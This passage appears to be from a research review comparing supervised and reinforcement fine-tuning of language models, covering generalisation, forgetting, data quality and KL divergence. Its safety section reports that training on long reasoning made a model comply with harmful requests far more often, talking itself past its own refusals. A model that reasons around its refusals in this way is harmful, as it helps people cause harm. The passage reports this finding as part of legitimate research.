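RFT did best in all three groups. SFT with long chains of thought came fairly close in maths, so the difference outside maths is not just because one model learned more. Both SFT models improved at other reasoning, mostly because of one planning test on which the base model had scored only 10.7. On programming, SFT with long chains of thought lowered the score from 29.7 to 21.9, while RFT raised it to 40.6.

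### Measuring transfer

Huan and colleagues summarise such results in a transferability index. For each test, they divide the change in score by the score before training. They average these relative gains within a group *g* and compare the result with the same average for maths:

$$\text{TI}_g = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

A positive index means that the other group of tests improved along with maths. For example, RFT raised scores by a relative average of 176% on the maths tests and 52% on the non-reasoning tests, for an index of 29. SFT with thinking gained 157% on maths but lost 65% on the non-reasoning tests, for an index of −41.

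The sign of the index is informative, but its size can mislead. SFT without thinking lost less on non-reasoning tasks than SFT with thinking did, yet its index is −250. This is because the index divides by the gain in maths, which was very small. Tests with low starting scores also dominate the average relative gain. For other reasoning tasks, the paper reports an index of 68.6 for SFT with thinking and 79.6 for RFT, but the formula gives about 86 and 84. The planning test accounts for nearly all of both values. On the other three tests, the average relative gain is −1% for SFT with thinking and +26% for RFT.

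### Did SFT make the model forget?

Much of the drop from 45.7 to 21.1 on non-reasoning tasks may reflect the way the model answers rather than severe forgetting. In HaluEval, one of the four tests, the model judges whether a text contains made-up information, so guessing would score about 50%. The SFT model with thinking scored 2.3%, presumably because the scoring program couldn't find an answer in most of its responses.

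Qwen3-14B, the finished model that Qwen's developers made from the same base, provides a useful check because users can switch its thinking on or off. Its weights are the same in both modes, so it can't have forgotten anything in one of them:

| Test | Qwen3-14B, thinking off | Qwen3-14B, thinking on | SFT, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 44.1 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 90.5 | 42.9 | 42.3 |
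| Spotting made-up information (HaluEval) | 70.7 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 74.9 | 66.1 | 38.2 |

On the first three tests, turning thinking on is alone enough to lower the score to about the level of the SFT model. The SFT model does much worse than the model with thinking turned on only on MC-TACO, so that drop is the most likely to reflect a real loss of ability. Long thinking doesn't explain all the low scores, though, because SFT on solutions without it also scored only 3.3 on HaluEval and 41.4 on IFEval.

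Overthinking can be as bad for a user as forgetting. Huan and colleagues asked their models to repeat a request word for word and then write a resignation email. The RFT model did both, but the SFT model reasoned repetitively about the instructions for more than 3,000 tokens and never produced a proper email.

### Comparing published models

Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 published models. In their main comparison, all nine SFT models had a negative index on non-reasoning tasks, while four of the five RFT models had a positive one. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the two groups had different starting points. All five RFT models started from base models, but seven of the nine SFT models started from instruction-tuned models, which already followed instructions well and could lose much of that ability.

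Two of the 32-billion-parameter models, LIMO (SFT) and DAPO-Qwen-32B (RFT), have nearly equal indices of −6.7 and −6.8. Yet LIMO's average on the non-reasoning tests fell only from 60.3 to 57.0, while DAPO-Qwen-32B's fell from 54.8 to 40.4. The indices are close because the RFT model started from much lower maths scores and gained more. SFT on a small, carefully chosen set like LIMO's can therefore reduce non-reasoning performance less than a long RFT run does.

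The controlled comparison is more convincing, and similar experiments had similar results. Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base by SFT on solutions to 232,000 problems from many subjects, the data set used to train General-Reasoner, an existing RFT model. The SFT model averaged 23.3 on the non-reasoning tests, while the RFT model averaged 45.9, about the same as the base model. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) describes a comparison of the two methods on identical data, starting from two smaller base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B. RFT again generalised well across subjects, while SFT "sometimes" led to forgetting.

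These comparisons used the same problems for both methods, but other training conditions differed. In the 47,000-problem experiment, SFT's learning rate was 50 times as high as RFT's, and RFT trained on 16 attempts for every solution SFT trained on. Hou and colleagues later found that SFT generalised about as well as RFT when it trained on as many solutions.

### Starting from a reasoning model

None of the three main studies fine-tuned a model that already reasoned at length. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) did, in a comparison of SFT and RFT on abductive reasoning, which means finding the best explanation for a set of observations. SFT used synthetic chains of thought for problems from the same pool as RFT, and both methods trained the same small set of added weights. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the starting model, RFT with a reward for correct answers beat SFT on average and on 9 of 11 held-out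 tasks. With Qwen3-4B, it beat SFT on all 11. This suggests that the advantage can extend to reasoning models, though the result also depends on the quality of the synthetic chains of thought.

Together, these studies support at most the conclusion that SFT on one fixed response per problem often worsens a model's performance outside its training task, and that RFT on the same problems usually harms it less and sometimes improves it. They don't establish that this holds with few examples, because apart from the 1,000 navigation routes, the training sets in the three main studies contained at least 3,000 problems.

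## Does supervised fine-tuning catch up with better data and longer training?

Many of the comparisons in which SFT generalised badly used weak data or short training. Chu and colleagues trained on bare formulas and street directions with no reasoning, and Huan and colleagues made only about one and a half passes through their worked solutions. In 2026 two teams ran SFT for longer or on more or better solutions, and it did much better outside maths. Both teams started from base models, so their results apply only indirectly to a model that already reasons.

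### Scores that fall and then recover

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base, which Huan and colleagues had also used, on 20,480 maths problems. The larger Qwen3-32B wrote several long solutions to each problem, a program checked the final answers, and the team kept one correct solution per problem. They trained for eight passes over this set, each taking 80 steps, and tested the model along the way.

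The table gives averages over three runs. LiveCodeBench tests programming, GPQA Diamond tests science, and IFEval tests whether a model follows formatting instructions. The last column gives the average response length on programming problems.

| Passes | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IFEval | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 800 |
| ¼ | 68.2 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 14,700 |
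| ½ | 88.1 | 38.6 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 21,400 |
| 1 | 90.6 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 18,800 |
| 2 | 93.4 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 61.7 | 16,600 |
| 4 | 94.9 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 13,400 |
| 8 | 95.3 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 12,600 |

After a quarter of a pass, all four scores had dropped, and the programming score had more than halved. After one pass, the model was much better at maths and somewhat better at programming and science, but was still worse at following instructions than before training. In a separate one-pass run with a lower learning rate, the damage looked worse, with scores of 34.4 on LiveCodeBench and 40.5 on IFEval. After eight passes, all four scores were above where they had started, so stopping after one pass would have given the misleading impression that SFT on maths damages other abilities.

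The drop seems to have happened because the model learned to write long responses before it learned to finish them. After a quarter of a pass through the training set, its average response on MMLU-Pro was 27,300 tokens long, and the test cut responses off at 32,768, so many probably reached the limit before they ended. Forgetting probably doesn't explain the drop, because the training set contained only maths and could hardly have retaught the model to program.

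Ren and colleagues saw much the same curve when DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions, and when they trained on programming problems instead of maths. But instruction following didn't always recover. With Granite-4.1-8B-Base, eight passes raised LiveCodeBench from 7.8 to 43.8 but lowered IFEval from 55.2 to 42.3. InternLM2.5-20B-Base also ended about 4 points below its starting score on IFEval.

### The same problems again, or new ones?

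Eight passes take eight times as many training steps as one pass, so the extra steps might have helped more than the repetition. To test this, Ren and colleagues trained two models for 640 steps each with a batch size of 32, one on about 2,500 problems repeated eight times and the other on about 20,000 problems used once. The last row of the table shows the main run, which also took 640 steps but used much larger batches.

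| Training | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 problems, eight passes | 61.7 | 51.7 | 59.9 | 63.4 |
| 20,000 problems, one pass | 48.0 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 59.8 |
| 20,000 problems, eight passes | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |

Repetition clearly produced better scores on AIME, where each score is an average over ten attempts, and on the other tests. The base model scored 14.7 on AIME, so training on 2,500 problems produced about 92% of the gain from training on 20,000, which took eight times the computation.

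This is useful to anyone with a limited supply of worked solutions, and it is consistent with the s1 experiment, which made five passes over 1,000 solutions. A one-pass comparison can therefore put SFT at a disadvantage even when the data set is large. But very aggressive training eventually lowered scores, even in maths.

### What the solutions have to contain

Ren and colleagues then varied the solutions. They removed the long thinking from Qwen3-32B's responses, leaving only the summary and answer at the end. They also took solutions to the same problems from NuminaMath, a large collection of competition maths. Finally, they made a set of 20,000 Countdown puzzles, again with long solutions written by Qwen3-32B. In Countdown, the player combines a few numbers to reach a target, for example 4 × 7 − 9 = 19.

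| Training of Qwen3-14B-Base | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| SFT, long maths solutions | 95.1 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
| SFT, their summaries only | 82.4 | 17.0 | 40.3 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
| SFT, NuminaMath solutions | 74.8 | 14.0 | 20.4 | 59.0 | 52.8 |
| SFT, long Countdown solutions | 91.5 | 41.7 | 43.8 | 65.4 | 61.3 |
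| GRPO, same maths problems | 86.6 | 19.7 | 44.0 | 70.9 | 65.9 |

Training on NuminaMath lowered every score in the table, and the scores hardly recovered with more passes over the data. Ye and colleagues had also found that NuminaMath solutions made a model worse. A team that trained its SFT baseline on this collection could easily conclude that SFT doesn't generalise.

This experiment can't show how well careful expert reasoning would have worked as training data. Ren and colleagues call the NuminaMath solutions "human-crafted", but they also describe them as typically short, of mixed quality and sometimes missing steps. Nobody wrote these solutions to show a model how an expert thinks. Ren and colleagues also kept only those Qwen3-32B solutions that had correct answers, and they mention no such filter for NuminaMath.

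The fairest comparison for NuminaMath is with Qwen3-32B's summaries, which are also short and cover the same problems. Training on the summaries raised all five scores. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to quality, but Qwen3-32B belongs to the same family as the model being trained, so its style was probably more familiar to that model. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

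The most surprising gain in the table came from Countdown puzzles, which need only arithmetic. Training on them raised the AIME score from 14.7 to 41.7, far more than training on summaries of real maths solutions did. The model can't have learned competition maths from these puzzles. It apparently learned to try an approach, notice when it fails, go back and check its work. A model that already reasons has this habit, so it should gain much less from such training.

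### A weak run of reinforcement learning

The last row of the table comes from a GRPO run on the same problems with the same number of updates. SFT scored higher on all five reasoning tests, leading by 46 points on AIME. Results were mixed on instruction following and other general tests. Ren and colleagues don't claim SFT is better in general, because they didn't match the total computation and GRPO is sensitive to its settings.

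Their caution is justified, because the GRPO run looks weak. It added only 5 points on AIME, whereas RFT in Huan and colleagues' experiment nearly doubled the same base model's average over four maths tests. SFT also trained on Qwen3-32B's reasoning, while GRPO used only final answers and the base model's own attempts, so the comparison mostly shows how much SFT gains from a strong teacher.

### Weaker models copy the length

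Long solutions helped large models more than small ones. After the same eight passes, Qwen3-8B-Base gained 13 points on MATH500 but only 2 on LiveCodeBench. Qwen3-1.7B-Base fell from 58.9 to 56.2 on MATH500 and from 9.1 to 7.0 on LiveCodeBench, although its MMLU-Pro score rose from 22.0 to 33.7.

At the end of training, the smallest model still wrote about 29,000 tokens per programming problem, close to the limit. On one number theory problem, it found the right candidates early, then repeated "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it ran out of tokens, imitating the form of checking without making progress.

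Ren and colleagues also compared how well the 1.7B and 14B models predicted the words of 11 long training solutions. The larger model's advantage was greatest on words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", which mark a conclusion or a change of direction. The smaller model predicted the calculations reasonably well but was worse at predicting when a solution would change direction.

Model size only partly explains how much a model gains from training on Countdown puzzles. InternLM2.5-20B-Base is larger than Qwen3-14B-Base but weaker at maths, and the puzzles raised its MATH500 score by less than 1 point. A habit of searching for solutions and checking them is of little use to a model that doesn't know enough maths.

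### A cost in safety

SFT on the long maths solutions made the model comply with harmful requests much more often. Ren and colleagues tested it on HEx-PHI, a set of 300 such requests, and had GPT-4.1 judge the responses. Qwen3-14B-Base complied fully with 20.0% of the requests before training, 23.3% after SFT on the summaries, and 53.7% after SFT on the long solutions. Both training sets contain the same problems and final solutions, so the long thinking must have caused the difference.

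The base model often refused in a sentence or two. After training on long solutions, it would note the danger, reason that the request could be for educational purposes, and then answer with warnings. Ren and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat obstacles as things to work around, including its own refusals. A phrase detector found this kind of self-persuasion in 67.3% of responses, up from 6.3% before training. That increase is weaker evidence than the rise in compliance, because longer reasoning gives the detector more chances to find its phrases.

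They give no safety score for the GRPO run, so it is unclear whether RFT would have avoided this decline in safety. They also tested only base models. Finished reasoning models have usually had safety training, so further SFT might affect them differently.

### Giving SFT as many solutions as RFT has rollouts

Hou and colleagues looked at a different imbalance, in the number of solutions per problem. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 17,391 maths problems, with 8 rollouts for each. Then they fine-tuned the same base model on SFT sets of different sizes:

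- about 15,000 solutions, one correct solution for each problem where they could find one
- 39,623 correct solutions, as many per problem as RFT had found during training
- 138,264 solutions, as many as RFT had rollouts, including 98,641 with wrong answers

Each set has two versions, one generated by Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and the other by the model produced by the RFT run. The two versions were also mixed. The table gives average scores over twelve tests outside maths, covering science, planning, common sense and other subjects.

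| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Number of solutions | General reasoning average |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.8 |
| RFT | – | 43.8 |
| SFT, Qwen3-14B's solutions | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT, RFT-trained model's solutions | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT, 70% RFT-trained model, 30% Qwen3-14B | about 15,000 | 40.1 |
| SFT, Qwen3-14B's solutions | 138,264 | 36.7 |
| SFT, RFT-trained model's solutions | 138,264 | 43.7 |
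| SFT, 90% RFT-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 138,264 | 44.4 |

SFT did as well as RFT when it used the RFT-trained model's solutions in matched numbers. Hou and colleagues say the best mixture generalises better than RFT, but it is safer to read the result as a tie. The mixture leads by only 0.6 points, and each average has a standard error of about 0.4 from the choice of test questions alone. Hou and colleagues also trained each model only once, so the runs could differ by chance.

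With the 39,623 correct solutions, SFT already came close to RFT. But more data did not always help, since the general reasoning score rose when Hou and colleagues cut the set of one solution per problem to the roughly 10,000 problems that RFT had solved at least once.

### The RFT run came first

The solutions that let SFT catch up came mostly or entirely from a model that had already been through RFT, which somebody who wants to use SFT instead of RFT doesn't have. Even with 138,264 solutions from Qwen3-14B, which anyone can download, SFT reached only 36.7, which is 3 points above the base model and 7 below RFT.

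The gap was smaller with another starting model, Qwen3-8B-Base. SFT with the full number of solutions averaged 39.7 when Qwen3-14B wrote them and 42.1 when the RFT-trained model did, compared with 42.5 for RFT. An even mixture reached 42.6.

These results are good evidence that copying doesn't by itself make a model generalise badly, since SFT on the right text can reproduce nearly all of what RFT achieved. They are much weaker evidence that SFT can replace RFT, because in this experiment RFT produced that text.

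### How much of the gap is answer format?

In this experiment, the base model scored 9.2 on MMLU-Pro, and 1.1 after SFT on 15,607 solutions from Qwen3-14B. These scores probably reflect unreadable answers more than lost knowledge. The related test MMLU-Pro+ has the same problem, with a score of 0.8 after SFT.

RFT raised the average across the twelve tests by 10 points, but 88% of that gain came from four of them: MMLU-Pro, MMLU-Pro+, BIG-Bench Hard and a planning test. The base model had scored under 25 on all four. On the other eight tests, the average rose only from 42.6 to 44.3.

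Leaving out just MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+ changes the comparison between the methods:

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | All twelve tests | Without the two MMLU-Pro tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| RFT | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT, 15,607 solutions by Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 41.7 |
| SFT, 14,512 solutions by the RFT-trained model | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT, about 15,000 mixed solutions | 40.1 | 44.5 |

RFT's lead over SFT trained on Qwen3-14B's solutions shrinks from 9 points to 3, and SFT on the mixed set almost matches RFT with only one solution per problem. A good part of RFT's apparent advantage in generalisation may therefore come from stating answers in a form the grading program can read.

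The same doubt applies to the benefit of more solutions. Increasing the number of solutions written by the RFT-trained model from 14,512 to 138,264 raised the average score by 5 points, but Hou and colleagues give only averages for the runs with 138,264 solutions. If the larger set only brought the two MMLU-Pro scores up to RFT's level, that would account for 3.7 of those points. Counting how many responses contained a readable answer would resolve the doubt.

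### More solutions, but no more labels

Going from 15,000 solutions to 138,000 took more computation but no extra human annotation, because models wrote all of the solutions and both methods used the same reference answers.

In the largest set, 71% of the solutions ended in a wrong answer. SFT treated them as correct, but general reasoning still improved. When Hou and colleagues replaced about 10,000 of the wrong solutions with correct ones, the average score hardly changed (43.7 before, 43.4 after). Two models they used to judge samples of the wrong solutions rated the steps correct or mostly correct in 91% and 82% of cases, so the model being trained could still learn from those steps. It may also have learned mostly how to lay out an argument, as in the earlier experiments where wrong answers did little harm.

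All these SFT runs used the same learning rate as the low-rate run in which Ren and colleagues saw programming and instruction following decline. They went over their data once, so the larger sets also gave the model many more training steps. To control for this, Hou and colleagues trained for several passes on smaller sets while keeping computation roughly constant, and general reasoning got worse as the number of different solutions fell.

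This result seems to contradict Ren and colleagues' finding that repetition beat variety, but the two teams varied different things. Ren and colleagues compared a few problems seen often with many problems seen once. Hou and colleagues kept the problems the same and compared eight different solutions to each with fewer solutions repeated. Both results would follow if a model benefits from seeing the same problem several times, and benefits more when the solution is different each time. None of these experiments tested that directly.

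### Rare methods

Hou and colleagues think that variety helps because a larger set of solutions includes rarer methods. They had Qwen3-32B label the methods in each solution, such as modular arithmetic or proof by contradiction, which gave 138 methods. The RFT-trained model's solutions covered 101 of these with one solution per problem and 132 with eight.

Hou and colleagues also trained a model on solutions that used only the common methods. On MMLU-Pro, rare methods then appeared in 40 correct responses, compared with 108 after training on ordinary solutions. This shows that a model uses rare methods more if it has seen them in training. They don't report how much the model's overall score depended on rare methods, and the problem of unreadable answers also affects this test.

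A proof about a very small transformer supports the idea. Each training question has *K* correct methods, one common and the rest rare, while each test question contains the clue for only one of them. SFT strengthens each method according to how often it appears in the data. If a method makes up at least 1/log *K* of the solutions, the model learns it almost perfectly, but if it makes up 1/*K* or less, the model succeeds at most half the time. With 100 methods, the thresholds are about 22% and 1%. RFT learns all the methods equally well because any correct answer earns the same reward.

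The result for RFT depends on the assumption that the small transformer starts with no preference between methods, so RFT rewards them all equally from the beginning. A real language model starts with strong preferences, and RFT can reinforce those instead.

### Two teachers, both correct

Even correct solutions to the same problems can differ in value. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, collected about 500,000 maths problems and had both DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b solve them. They kept only correct solutions and trained four base models on each set. The table gives the average over five maths tests:

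| Starting model | DeepSeek-R1's solutions | gpt-oss-120b's solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 62.7 |

All four models did better with gpt-oss-120b as the teacher, although DeepSeek-R1's solutions were easier for them to predict. The training loss levelled off at 0.2 to 0.3 on DeepSeek-R1's solutions and at about 0.6 on gpt-oss-120b's. This complicates the idea that the best solutions to train on are those closest to what the model would write itself. It also means that a low training loss is a poor guide to choosing a data set.

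Li and colleagues trace the difference to how the two teachers reason. They had another model label each step, and 33.3% of DeepSeek-R1's steps proposed a new idea, compared with 22.5% of gpt-oss-120b's. DeepSeek-R1 also tended to propose several ideas in a row without working any of them out. Models trained on its solutions did the same and sometimes returned to dead ends.

To test this, they counted the steps containing words such as "perhaps" and "alternatively" in each DeepSeek-R1 solution. Training Qwen3-8B on the half of the solutions with the fewest such steps raised its average from 57.4 to 59.6, and training on the other half lowered it to 56.2. Removing the longest 20% of solutions lowered the average to 54.5, so length alone wasn't the problem. The 2.2-point gain from filtering closes less than half of the gap to gpt-oss-120b.

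Ren and colleagues credit backtracking for their good results and Li and colleagues blame too much branching for bad ones, but the two views are reasonably compatible. In Ren and colleagues' main run, phrases like "wait" and "let me recheck" appeared 26 times per thousand tokens in wrong science answers after half a pass through the training data, and 10 times after eight passes. The model overused these phrases at first, then used them less. A survey by Yu and colleagues cites a study in which accuracy similarly rose and then fell as chains of thought got longer. The best length increased with task difficulty and decreased with model strength.

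All five of Li and colleagues' tests were in maths, so they measured generalisation only to new problems of the same kind. The researchers also did no RFT run for comparison.

### Models that read images

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared the two methods on vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They started from four general-purpose Qwen models that had not been trained to reason at length. The problems came from the same collections for both methods and covered geometry, charts and science. SFT used about 50,000 worked solutions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and RFT used about 30,000 problems with final answers. The table gives averages over four visual maths tests:

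| Starting model | Before | SFT | GRPO | DAPO | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3 | 33.0 | 31.4 | 31.0 | 34.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1 | 47.7 | 45.7 | 47.0 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5 | 49.6 | 47.8 | 49.7 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 56.0 | 55.2 |

SFT beat GRPO on the three weaker models and lost narrowly on the strongest. Yu and colleagues attribute this to weak models getting too few rollouts right to provide a training signal. Another possible reason is that the strongest model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was one of the two teachers, so it had generated part of its own SFT data and had little to learn from that part. The advantage of SFT may therefore shrink as the student approaches the teacher, regardless of how well RFT works.

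With 1,000 to 5,000 problems, SFT did better than GRPO on all the models tested, and SFT on 2,000 worked solutions roughly matched GRPO on 20,000 final answers. With more data, GRPO kept improving while SFT levelled off. This is some of the most direct evidence that SFT makes better use of a small data set. However, the GRPO runs may have been too short. The main runs used two passes over the problems in batches of 512, so 2,000 problems would give GRPO only about 8 updates, compared with about 47 for SFT. By contrast, Wang and colleagues ran GRPO for 2,000 steps on a single problem. A fair test with few examples would train both methods until they stop improving.

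Outside reasoning, SFT and GRPO lowered scores by about the same amount. On five tests of general image understanding, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average fell from 69.3 to 67.4 after SFT and to 67.1 after GRPO. The source of the solutions mattered more than the method. SFT did noticeably more damage when Yu and colleagues replaced the Qwen solutions with a set from more varied sources. Removing the instruction to think before answering made little difference, so overthinking probably doesn't explain the loss here.

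## Why might learning from one's own attempts change a model less?

In Hou and colleagues' experiments, SFT came close to RFT when the training text came from a model that had been through RFT. The text a model trains on may therefore matter more than the training method. In RFT, that text is the model's own current attempts, and several teams think this is why RFT causes less forgetting. A problem usually has many correct solutions. RFT reinforces those the model already tends to write, while SFT trains it to copy whichever solution is in the data.

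### An example with two right answers

Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time, B 10% of the time, and a wrong answer 30% of the time. A and B are both right, perhaps because they are two wordings of the same solution. The model can reach 100% accuracy by dropping the wrong answer and keeping A and B in proportion, which gives A a probability of 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.857 and B 0.143. It can also reach 100% by copying labels that all say B until it always answers B, but this changes the model much more.

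KL divergence puts a number on the change:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y)\,\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

Here *q* is the new model, *p* is the original, and the divergence is measured in nats. In the first case, the probabilities of A and B have both grown by a factor of 1 / 0.7, so the divergence is ln(1 / 0.7) = 0.357. In the second case, it is ln(1 / 0.1) = 2.303.

RFT need not end at exactly 0.857 and 0.143. A appears six times as often as B among the rewarded attempts, so training may favour it even more. Even if the model always answered A, its divergence would be only ln(1 / 0.6) = 0.511. SFT on labels that were all A would have the same result, so SFT changes the model a lot only when the labels differ from what it would have written.

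*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves a general version of this. With right-or-wrong rewards, policy-gradient training converges to the always-correct model with the smallest KL(new ‖ original). The proof assumes a simple class of models that doesn't generally include neural networks, so for a language model the result describes only a tendency.

The example and the proof use KL(new ‖ original), but the paper's experiments measure KL(original ‖ new), which averages over the original model's answers. In the example, that value is infinite for both new models, because neither gives the wrong answer that the original gave 30% of the time. If each new model kept a 1% chance of every answer it dropped, the values would be 0.78 and 3.25, so the two models would still rank in the same order.

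### Three tasks and six retention tests

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned the instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on maths problems, chemistry questions and software tool use. RFT used GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. For SFT, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the maths solutions and GPT-4o the chemistry solutions, and the team kept one correct solution per question. They measured forgetting with six tests unrelated to the new tasks: HellaSwag and Winogrande for common sense, TruthfulQA for common misconceptions, MMLU for general knowledge, IFEval for following instructions, and HumanEval for programming.

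A run that learns less will usually forget less too, so comparing one SFT run with one RFT run can mislead. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning the new skill and keeping old abilities. As the new skill improved, scores on the old tests hardly changed with RFT but fell with SFT, most sharply in the maths experiment. On chemistry and tool use, SFT models kept some of their old abilities up to a moderate level of new skill, then lost them quickly. SFT on chemistry had the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

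Answer format could explain part of SFT's decline, as in earlier comparisons, particularly after a small model has copied DeepSeek-R1's long solutions. To check this, the team compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a measure where 1 means no change from the original model, the RFT model scored 0.94 and an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56. SFT had therefore changed more than how the model states its answers.

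### Odd and even digits

Testing many possible causes of forgetting takes thousands of training runs, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a small version of the problem. They trained a three-layer network on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing. They then fine-tuned it only to classify digits as odd or even, and measured how well it still classified clothing.

The network answers with a digit, and any digit of the right parity counts as correct. For a picture of a 6, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all right. RFT rewarded any correct answer. One SFT data set labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones.

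RFT again forgot less at the same accuracy. When the researchers plotted forgetting against KL(original ‖ new), measured on the digit task, the SFT and RFT runs fell on a single curve. The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve explains, for this and other measures of change:

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(original ‖ new) | 0.96 |
| KL(new ‖ original) | 0.93 |
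| Total variation between the outputs | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, best of three measures | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations, better of two measures | 0.55 |

The direction of KL makes little difference here. The length of training can't fully explain the link between KL and forgetting. Almost any measure of change will grow during a training run and so correlate with forgetting, but the weight and activation measures did much worse than KL. In the language-model experiments, KL(original ‖ new) had an R² of 0.71, which is still a strong relationship. It is useful because developers can measure KL on the new task without knowing which old abilities are at risk.

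If forgetting depends on KL, SFT should forget little when its labels are chosen to keep KL low. For each digit, the team calculated the distribution of correct labels closest to the original network's output. Like the first option in the example, this keeps the network's right answers in their original proportions. The network forgot even less after SFT on these "oracle" labels than after RFT.

### Do the wrong attempts matter?

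GRPO differs from SFT in two ways that might prevent forgetting. It trains on the model's own attempts, and it makes wrong attempts less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two with four methods on the chemistry task:

| Source of the text | Pushes wrong answers down | Uses right answers only |
|---|---|---|
| The model's current attempts | GRPO | 1–0 Reinforce |
| Fixed text from elsewhere | SimPO | SFT |

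1–0 Reinforce gives each right attempt a weight of 1 and ignores wrong ones. SimPO uses supplied responses and trains the model to prefer the right ones over the wrong ones. 1–0 Reinforce preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO, while SimPO forgot about as much as SFT. Learning from wrong attempts therefore doesn't seem to explain why GRPO forgets less than SFT, at least on this task.

The team presents this as a refutation of *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which it says credits learning from negative examples. Lai and colleagues trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on seven visual tasks in a row. After the last task, accuracy on each task was on average 10.4 points below its best level with SFT and 2.3 points below with GRPO. On MMMU, a general test, SFT lowered the score from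 52.1 to 40.1, while GRPO raised it to 54.2. However, GRPO learned less on some tasks. On questions about pathology images, it reached 41.3%, compared with 62.2% for SFT.

The June 2026 version of the paper credits selective updates, which is a different argument from the one that Shenfeld and colleagues reject. GRPO skips problems on which all rollouts earn the same reward, whereas SFT pushes the model towards the given answer even if that answer is far beyond its ability. The four-way test doesn't rule this explanation out, because 1–0 Reinforce also learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails.

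Lai and colleagues' own evidence for selective updates is mixed. When they removed problems that the model never solved before training, average forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. Their reward also gave 10% of its weight to format. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, so a difference in format alone can produce full-sized advantages in a group of eight wrong answers. Hard problems could therefore still update the model in their runs.

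The two teams agree that an explicit KL penalty isn't the main cause. Shenfeld and colleagues trained without one. When Lai and colleagues removed theirs, the final average on the seven tasks fell only from 60.0 to 59.5, though training became unstable.

### How fresh the attempts have to be

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test of selective updates. The team trained instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models on three tasks: following instructions, general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown puzzles. Each task had 10,000 to 13,000 training problems. One SFT set contained correct responses from the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. For the other, the starting model attempted each problem five times and the team kept every correct response, which excluded problems the model never solved.

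The table shows the average number of points each model lost on tasks it was not training on. KL(original ‖ new) on the new task is in brackets.

| Starting model and new task | SFT on its own responses | SFT on the larger model's | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, instructions | 6.9 (52.4) | 26.2 (61.1) | 1.6 (2.6) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 34.6 (39.3) | 28.9 (48.4) | 0.3 (4.1) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | 25.3 (796.7) | 24.2 (1,254.7) | −0.6 (70.6) |
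| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instructions | 3.0 (25.0) | 6.2 (47.8) | 0.6 (1.5) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 (3.0) | 11.9 (9.2) | 0.5 (0.4) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 (896.1) | 29.5 (846.6) | 0.9 (34.9) |

SFT on the model's own correct responses still caused a lot of forgetting, so leaving out problems the model can't solve is not enough to prevent it.

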